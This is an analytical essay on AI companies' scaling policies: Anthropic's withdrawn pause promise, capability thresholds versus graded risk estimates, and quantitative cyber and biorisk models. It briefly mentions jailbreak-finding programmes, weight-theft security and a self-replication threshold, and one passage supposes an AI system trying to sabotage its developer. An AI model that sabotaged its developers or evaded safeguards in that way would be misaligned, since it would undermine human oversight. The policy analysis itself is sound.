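Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, counts the company's protection against jailbreaks as a partial success. Researchers prioritized classifiers that block help with weapons largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. The company then had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them fast and cheap to run, handle complaints from customers they wrongly blocked, and get partners who host the models to run the classifiers too. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. A published goal with leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate, and Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have got as far without something like it. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

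The effect on security was more mixed. The ASL-3 requirement led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. But Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from ordinary security. Staff also disagreed about what they had promised: some thought ASL-3 meant that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access could not steal the weights, while others thought it did not cover such employees. The threshold did not give everyone the same target, as it was supposed to, until somebody spelled out what ASL-3 required.

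Writing up the safeguards also helped. When Anthropic adopted ASL-3, it published a report on why it thought the protections were adequate. Staff who later wanted to loosen them would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. That pressure came from having to revise a public account, and a company could create the same pressure by publishing a graded account.

This is mostly one insider's testimony, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without the policy. But like the example above, it describes people building safeguards on time because they believed a release depended on them. That makes it better evidence for the commitment argument than anything in the written policies.

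### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic said it withdrew the promise to keep its own risks acceptable because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

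It split the old scheme into separate documents and lists. The measures needed to keep the whole industry safe became recommendations, under which a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic put its own ambitions into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It put its assessment of the danger into the Risk Reports.

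Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on its rivals. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. If a competitor only has one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but may not delay. In a follow-up post on the new policy, Mowshowitz points out that the list omits the most likely case, a close rival with weaker safeguards. By July, Anthropic had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the list does not cover.

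The Roadmap has produced at least one early result. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run from April to September. So a company can meet a public goal without threatening to halt anything. But Anthropic had picked a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and it judged the result itself.

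### Was it a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. His best evidence is what its staff used to say about the policy. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the company's promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

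Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded to critics that the company and many of its staff had made the promises sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgment. He wrote that the early versions contained "huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through". Those versions did not define "commitment" or explain how firmly anyone should take one in a document the company expected to amend. The tiers clarified when Anthropic was supposed to act, but not how strongly it was bound to.

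Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it was binding itself, and takes significant responsibility for the change. He defends it by arguing that a rigid promise about an unpredictable field can force a company into actions that do little for safety, which tends to discredit safety policies. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, people who know him disagree about whether this was always his view. One commenter calls his remarks over the years clear and consistent, and another responds by citing Karnofsky's own report on if-then commitments.

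GovAI's two reviewers disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They reasoned that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause, it would have had to either fall behind or invoke its exception. The exception, they thought, would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even when they added a lot. They thought withdrawing the promise openly was better than either. They had considered a pause unlikely anyway, but feared that other companies would copy the withdrawal without copying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

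Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he insists that Anthropic should face consequences for it, because public anger was the only way to enforce the promise. If people forgive a company whenever it has a good excuse, no one will value its next promise at the 8 units in the earlier example.

The promise slowed Anthropic down. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025 and describes a long and laborious process before it took effect a year later. The clarity of the old text also made the retreat easy to see. *TIME* reported that Anthropic was dropping its central safety pledge, which would have been hard to report if the company had only ever promised "appropriate" measures. So the thresholds made the promise harder to abandon, but they didn't stop Anthropic from abandoning it.

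### Competition, cost and uncertainty

Anthropic had three different reasons to retreat, and only one of them has anything to do with coarse tiers.

Competition would have undermined any unilateral promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". When a rival advances, a company that delays a release can lose customers. The harm from releasing a model also looks smaller, because the rival may soon release something just as dangerous. Both effects would be the same if Anthropic had promised to respond to a probability rather than a capability tier.

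The safeguards for the next thresholds were also too burdensome. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers once it reached those thresholds, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. If delay sets a developer back 500 units instead of 20, the loss of trust from breaking the promise is far too small to make the promise believable, even if it was once enough. A finer scale would not have made the required security less burdensome.

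The remaining reason was that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky had once imagined that a company would recognise danger early enough to act, with evidence strong enough to persuade governments. Instead, he found a wide gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show that it is high. Anthropic entered that gap for biological weapons in May 2025. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that position might seem to be raising a false alarm.

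A single threshold handles this kind of evidence badly, because the developer must answer yes or no for a year or more when the evidence supports only "perhaps". But uncertainty alone did not make Anthropic abandon its promise. Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4 too, and it applied the stronger safeguards anyway because they were ready and affordable. If security against state attackers had been equally affordable and rivals had been bound by the same rule, it could have done the same again. Even if Anthropic had known for certain that a model had crossed the next threshold, it could not have afforded to keep its promise. Competition and cost therefore explain most of the retreat, and the coarseness of the tiers explains the least.

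### Judgments close to a line

Sharp lines also create pressure to underestimate risk, even before a company breaks any promise. Karnofsky reports enormous pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models lacked the capabilities that would have triggered a slowdown and that its safeguards were on track. He does not think the company actually made unreasonable judgments, but a safety policy should not reward staff for underestimating risk.

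To see how the shape of a rule affects this, suppose that staff can defend any test score up to 5 points below their honest estimate. Under one rule, a score of 80 triggers safeguards that cost 100 units. Under a sliding scale, safeguards cost nothing up to a score of 70, then 5 units more for each point, up to 100 units at a score of 90.

| Honest estimate | Lowest defensible reading | Saved under a single line at 80 | Saved under the sliding scale |
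|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 69 | 0 | 20 |
| 79 | 74 | 0 | 25 |
| 83 | 78 | 100 | 25 |
| 88 | 83 | 0 | 25 |
| 93 | 88 | 0 | 10 |

If models are spread evenly along the scale, the average saving from understating the estimate is the same under both rules. The single line concentrates that saving on the few models just above the threshold, where the decision matters most, while the sliding scale spreads it thinly over many. Staff who would understate an estimate to save 100 units might not do so to save 25, because they also risk their reputations and may have to persuade colleagues. In that case the sliding scale removes the problem. If understating an estimate involves no risk or effort, the sliding scale makes the problem worse, because staff then understate nearly every estimate instead of a few.

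A company can also change its thresholds and the safeguards attached to them. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for them. Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard at a late stage, and it replaced the junior research threshold with a higher one soon after admitting doubts about the old one. GovAI notes that Anthropic also dropped its promise to write an affirmative case once a model crossed the old threshold.

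This pattern could mean that the company changes its commitments when they are about to constrain it. But companies also learn most about a threat when their models approach it, so honest corrections would cluster there too. Drafts of version 3.0 had been circulating for months before the junior research threshold became hard to rule out. Thomas concludes, consistent with Kaplow, that it was extremely hard to set crisp thresholds sensibly years in advance. Outsiders cannot tell from the timing whether a revision is honest or merely convenient, but they can at least see that it happened.

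Anthropic's solution was to attach milder consequences to its findings. Karnofsky expects people to write more honestly about risk when an unwelcome conclusion would not force the company to stop. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its research threshold fits his prediction, but it came in a securities filing, where a company has strong legal reasons to disclose bad news.

The drawback is that an honest finding may not lead to any action. Mowshowitz complains that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains no gate that a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic grades its own arguments: "They decide what is a good argument." He expects that a company with enough at stake can always produce a safety case that it finds convincing.

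Anthropic has so far used its discretion to delay training once, while the old rule never led to a delay. On 30 November, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps.

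This counts against the view that only a binding rule can make a company slow down. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, though six weeks may be too short to qualify. Voluntary delays are also harder for staff and rivals to plan around than a rule, because they cannot predict the next one.

### Tying a promise to a sliding scale

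Amodei's essay also contains a new promise that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The promise is easy to understand and precise enough for an auditor with access to check, but it asks for very little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it wholly inadequate and imagines AI reaching a critical level within six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

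The same rule could depend on a graded quantity. Under an invented formula, for example, the waiting period could be 28 days times the increase in the pace of AI progress over its old level of 1, so a pace of 2 would mean a wait of 28 days and a pace of 3 would mean 56. In August, people could have argued about whether Anthropic's pace was 1.97 or 2, but the answer would have changed the wait by less than a day. METR's later range of 1.5 to 2.8 would have given a wait of between 14 and 50 days, and the company would still have to say which figure in the range to use. If the policy specified the upper end, a company with poor evidence would wait longer, which would give it a reason to improve its measurements.

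Other promises could also grow with capability. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. As its models improved, a company could raise that minimum, monitor a larger share of its internal work, or test more often. Because each increase would be small, the company would have less reason to dispute it and would start preparing long before it faced a demand it could not meet.

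Some safeguards only work when they are complete. A partial jailbreak defence is of little use if attackers can go through the gaps, and Karnofsky says robustness fails unless many teams all do their part. Even a graded commitment therefore needs a threshold at which such safeguards must be fully in place. It could still phase in the preparation, for instance by requiring a design at one score, a working version at a higher score and full operation at a still higher one.

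Sliding scales also lack a clear point that prompts people to stop and reassess the danger. When Anthropic gave up its binary thresholds, Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly without ever setting off an alarm. Under the invented formula, a company whose pace rose from 2 to 4 would wait 84 days instead of 28, but the rule would never require it to halt. A single threshold also gives scattered teams a common deadline, which seems to be much of why the ASL-3 effort worked.

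A company could keep those advantages by increasing preparation and routine safeguards as the estimate rises, while also fixing one or two points at which it must stop until outsiders have reviewed the evidence. It would still have an incentive to judge that a model falls just below a stopping point, but a weaker one, because most of the safeguards required at that point would already be in place.

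No such design would solve the problem of competition, which did more than anything else to end the old promise. Amodei now wants the law to help and, according to ABC News, favours "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. Such a law would impose an if-then commitment on every developer within its reach. Anthropic is also drafting a policy on how fast AI development should go, due by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported. Pace varies by degree, so lawmakers could set either a single speed limit or duties that increase with speed. Either way, a company could be fined for breaking the rule and would no longer lose customers to domestic rivals by following it.

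## Can AI risk be estimated finely enough to replace or supplement tiers?

A limit on the pace of AI development, or a duty that grows with the risk, needs a numerical estimate of risk that people can trust. Tiers discard useful information only if such an estimate exists. Companies already have graded measures of capability, such as test scores, but an estimate of risk also has to cover how many people would try to do harm, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

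### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Some industries state acceptable risk as a number. Under US aviation rules, failures that stop a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, asked whether AI companies could set such limits too.

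"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (Koessler et al., 2024) favors risk thresholds over capability thresholds in principle. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so a company can apply the same limit to weapons and cyberattacks. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk its staff found is acceptable. But the paper describes estimates of AI risk as too unreliable to settle decisions. It therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds until estimates improve.

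Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator will accept at most an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, and analysts expect two serious attempts a year. A model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. If safeguards block nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help, the limit rises to 1 in 2,000 for attempts that do get it. No realistic trial with human participants could detect a change that small. Analysts would have to judge which ability would produce it, and the company could then test for that ability. This capability threshold is easier to check than the risk, but its accuracy depends on the analysts' judgment.

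Someone also has to choose the limit on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The period it covers matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months could miss a weapon that takes several years to build.

A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, which would make it harder for one person to lower the overall estimate by slightly underestimating every stage. They also suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own.

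### What experts agreed on

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The experts did not agree on how many tiers of risk thresholds there should be.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| There should be a single risk threshold, for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
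| There should be two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.02 |
| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
| There should be multiple tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |

The experts agreed more on how risk thresholds should work than on how many there should be. They supported one threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). Between the two, they thought companies should reduce risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate (0.90). This scheme has two risk thresholds, yet the statement proposing two got a neutral response. Perhaps some experts read it as ruling out any more.

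The surveyed experts moderately supported basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.56), although those from the private sector were neutral (−0.08). Overall, the experts wanted risk thresholds to inform release decisions (1.22) but had no clear view on making them a strict rule (0.00).

The experts worried about both kinds of threshold. The lack of reliable methods for estimating risk scored 1.23 as a problem and the limitations of model evaluations scored 1.21, so relying on capability thresholds doesn't avoid the measurement problem, at least in their view. They worried more that companies would play down risks (1.44). Only about 120 people answered the questions on problems and on the number of tiers, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a survey about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

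*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which summarises a discussion by a group that met at Oxford, goes further towards numbers and recommends tiers of expected harm. It advises risk managers to estimate likelihood and severity where possible. Where the error bars are too large, they should describe harmful scenarios and assign a lower tier when one appears only in part. They should use capability tiers only where scenarios fail as well, whereas Koessler and colleagues made capability thresholds the main tool for now.

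The two positions are closer than that in practice, because cybersecurity is the only field the memo singles out as ready for numerical estimates. Attacks are common, victims often report them, and weak AI systems will probably cause small losses before strong ones cause large losses. Schuett and three of SaferAI's risk modellers helped write the memo, so it isn't independent support for their other proposals.

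The memo also recommends sorting harms with a risk matrix, which Cox showed can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Anyone who has numerical estimates of likelihood and severity can avoid that mistake by comparing expected harms directly.

An advantage of tiers of expected harm is that they can reflect events outside the company. Caputo and colleagues would reassess models already on sale if someone found a new jailbreak or a skilled terrorist group formed, so a model could move up a tier even if its capabilities hadn't changed.

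### A network of probabilities

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object to yes-or-no cutoffs for cyber capabilities and, like Stelling and colleagues, to vague wording. They found a few numerical thresholds. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert's cost for certain attacks. OpenAI proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity in its 2023 framework but later dropped that threshold.

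One proposal is to use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked uncertain facts. Each fact has a probability that depends on the facts linked to it, and new evidence about one fact changes the probabilities of the others.

Phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link, makes a simple example. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of messages from an automated AI system and 12% of ordinary ones. Suppose, with invented numbers for the rest, that there is a 30% chance that a new model can write messages as good as the 54% kind, and that email filters let through a tenth of all attempts. The chance that an attempt gets a click is

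0.1 × (0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.12) = 2.5%

Now the model passes a test that capable models pass 80% of the time and others 20%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is capable rises from 30% to 63%, and the chance of a click rises to 3.9%. If companies then improve their filters so that only 5% of attempts get through, the chance of a click falls to 1.9%, which is lower than before the test. A capability tier could record at most the first of these changes.

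Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks and published no estimate of the risk. A real network would need far more links, and analysts would have to supply every probability and keep revising the links as attackers change their methods. Jackson and colleagues report that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities, that experts often disagree about how severe the threats are, and that security companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate some of them. The approach offers a way to organise a graded estimate, but it hasn't yet produced one that a company could use.

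### From a test score to a yearly loss

SaferAI has gone as far as calculating losses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to spying by states. Each multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

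One of the nine describes criminal gangs that break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, lock their files and demand a ransom. The calculation starts with an AI system's results on two sets of 40 tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains practice hacking puzzles, while BountyBench uses flaws in real software. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest task it could do. The best results they used at the time were 55% of tasks completed on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

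They then estimated what gangs achieve without AI. They made three rough estimates of how many attacks a gang attempts each year. The working capacity of a ten-person gang implied 150, and past successes implied 350. The third estimate assumed that a gang needs about 12 ransoms a year to stay motivated, that 10% of attacks work and that 30% of those victims pay, which gives 12 / (0.1 × 0.3), or 400. They chose 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500, giving most weight to working capacity.

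The model estimates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each of its 11 steps, such as getting in, spreading through the network and taking the data out. Two of the steps almost always succeed. If the other nine were equally hard, each would need a 77% chance of success to give 10% overall. If help from AI raised each of those nine to 85%, the overall chance would rise to 23%, so modest help at many steps can more than double the number of successful attacks.

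Finally, experts estimated how each quantity would change if gangs had an AI system able to do a given task. In the table, only the 200 attempts and the 10% chance of success come from the study. The other figures are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 240 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 12% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 |
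| Expected yearly loss | $500 million | $950 million |

Together, four increases of 10 or 20% nearly double the loss. But varying the number of attempts from 75 to 500 alone moves the loss without AI from $188 million to $1.25 billion, a larger change than the effect of AI. A mistake about the usual number of attempts scales both columns equally, so the model is better at estimating how much AI multiplies the loss than at estimating the loss in dollars.

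Even the multiplier depends on judgments that nobody can check. Murray and colleagues calculated how much each of the four quantities contributed to the uncertainty in the total, and none dominated. But the experts disagreed far more about the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit. Their disagreement about the first three also grew as the AI system's tasks got harder. No data link a solved hacking puzzle to the number of criminals who will take up ransomware. The step from a test score to the number of attacks and the damage they cause looks like the weakest in the calculation.

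Nine human experts made these estimates for the ransomware scenario only, because each had to supply about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts. The AI also made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but its estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimated increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the AI's. An earlier and simpler exercise, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), also found large differences between experts.

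Even the direction of some results is doubtful. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two (state espionage and ransomware against large companies). The researchers attribute the reductions partly to Claude's narrow ranges, which excluded the high values that had raised the average in the estimates without AI.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also left out safeguards and improvements in defence, and did not treat very large losses separately. But their model shows where experts disagree, which a tier would hide. If one expert expects 60 gangs and another expects 300, they can debate the number of gangs, and a company can look for evidence about it.

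The model also, in effect, groups AI systems into tiers. To limit the work, the researchers asked about only five tasks from each benchmark, so the estimated loss changes at only a few levels of ability. Systems that can do the hardest task all get the same estimate, however strong they are.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to build the same kind of model from past cases, so researchers have asked people to estimate the probability directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.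 It fell back to 0.4% if there were also stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

These figures are more useful than a tier to a government deciding whether to pay for the safeguards, because it can't tell from a "High" rating how much of the risk they would remove. Lowering the yearly chance from 1.5% to 0.4% would prevent at least 1,100 expected deaths a year.

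The forecasters were much worse at predicting when AI would reach that level. Most of the experts expected it after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. A government that had relied on their dates would have planned to act at least five years too late.

This mistake doesn't fully invalidate the conditional estimate, because the estimate applies from whenever a model passes the test. But people who thought the test was years away may have imagined that any model able to pass it would be far more capable in other ways than o3 was. If so, the 1.5% figure is an estimate of the danger from that imagined model rather than from o3.

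Experience won't settle the question soon, because 20 years would probably pass without such an epidemic whether the yearly chance was 0.3% or 1.5%. The forecasting tournament doesn't settle it either, because it gave no direct evidence about such small probabilities.

### Continuous measures of capability

Capability is easier to measure on a fine scale. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the form

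chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With k at about 1, which roughly fits the models of early 2025, a model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a trend that a series of tiers could not have shown.

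How much danger a given horizon implies depends on the threat. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour task, an attacker who can try ten times has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. An AI system trying to sabotage its developer might get caught the first time it failed, so its 20% chance on a single attempt would matter much more. The tasks also come mostly from software, so the horizon is weak evidence of whether a model can help a novice grow a virus. Measuring the horizon also requires tasks hard enough for the model to fail, and METR was running out of them when it tested Claude Mythos 5.

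OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measure that does not run out in the same way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

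perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word (or part of a word) that came next, and N is the number of predictions. A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/8 every time has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Companies can calculate perplexity to several decimal places, and a better model can nearly always lower it a little further.

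Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limits on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

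Perplexity can be measured precisely, but it is only loosely related to risk. A coarse judgment about whether a model can build a working cyberattack may be more useful to a regulator than a perplexity score with four decimal places. OpenAI's proposal would also turn the continuous measure back into thresholds, because companies still need to know when to stop and show their safeguards.

### Designs that keep both

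A company can keep its tiers and publish the graded evidence next to them. Each entry would give the tier, a best estimate with a range, the distance to the next threshold, and the evidence that would change the judgment. In August, Anthropic's entry for automated research could have read "not crossed; about 1.97 on one indicator, against a threshold of 2; plausibly above it". The tier would still determine which safeguards staff use, so the company's commitment would stay clear. Regulators with more at stake could apply their own cutoffs, and outsiders could track how the estimates change.

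The distance to a threshold should be given in time as well as points. If a model is six points below the threshold and scores have been rising by one to four points a month, the next model could cross it in six weeks to six months. People who have to build safeguards need that time range more than the score gap.

Stating in advance what would change a judgment can make it harder for a company to reinterpret unwelcome results. OpenAI treated Astra as High for biology and said that wet lab studies might change this. If it had named the share of novices who would have to fail before it lowered the tier, outsiders could have compared the eventual result with that threshold. This would not stop a company from skewing its original estimate.

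A company could also publish a probability for each tier, which a network like the one Jackson and colleagues propose could produce. It might report a 10% chance that a model is below High, 75% that it is at High and 15% that it is at Critical. Readers could then tell whether the company thinks a model has probably crossed a threshold or merely cannot rule that out. Outsiders could also score the probabilities for accuracy whenever later tests settled which tier was right.

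The company would also have to say what probability of a model being Critical triggers the stricter safeguards. Suppose that treating a Critical model as High does nine times as much harm as treating a High model as Critical. The company should then use the Critical safeguards whenever the probability is above 10%, because the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal at 10%. With a stated cutoff, an auditor can check whether the company is being precautionary, although staff who want to avoid the safeguards could still report a probability just below the cutoff.

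Like Google DeepMind, Caputo and colleagues want a safety buffer below each boundary, but they would make it wider where the tests are less accurate and at higher tiers. This answers the objection that capability scores are too noisy to use on a fine scale, because noisier scores would require more caution. The buffer works only if someone other than the company estimates the error, since the company could shrink the buffer by understating the error.

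Risk estimates are too unreliable to decide whether a model is released, but Koessler and colleagues suggest that they could prompt closer scrutiny. If the estimated risk passed a limit, the company would have to tell its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outside evaluators. A false alarm would then create some extra work rather than cancel a product, so the estimates would not need to be as accurate, and staff would gain less by understating the risk. The estimates could also show when a capability threshold is set at the wrong level, for instance because safeguards have become cheaper or attackers more numerous.

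The most ambitious design in the Oxford memo is a risk budget. A company would estimate the harm a model might do and how much each safeguard would reduce it, then choose any combination of safeguards that brought the total below the limit. This addresses the objection that fixed tiers require the same safeguards regardless of cost or effectiveness. It also relies most heavily on the numbers that SaferAI's experts disagreed about. Cybersecurity is the sensible place to try it, because a forecast of next year's ransomware attacks can be compared with the attacks that victims report. For biological weapons, nobody could check whether a company had stayed within its budget.
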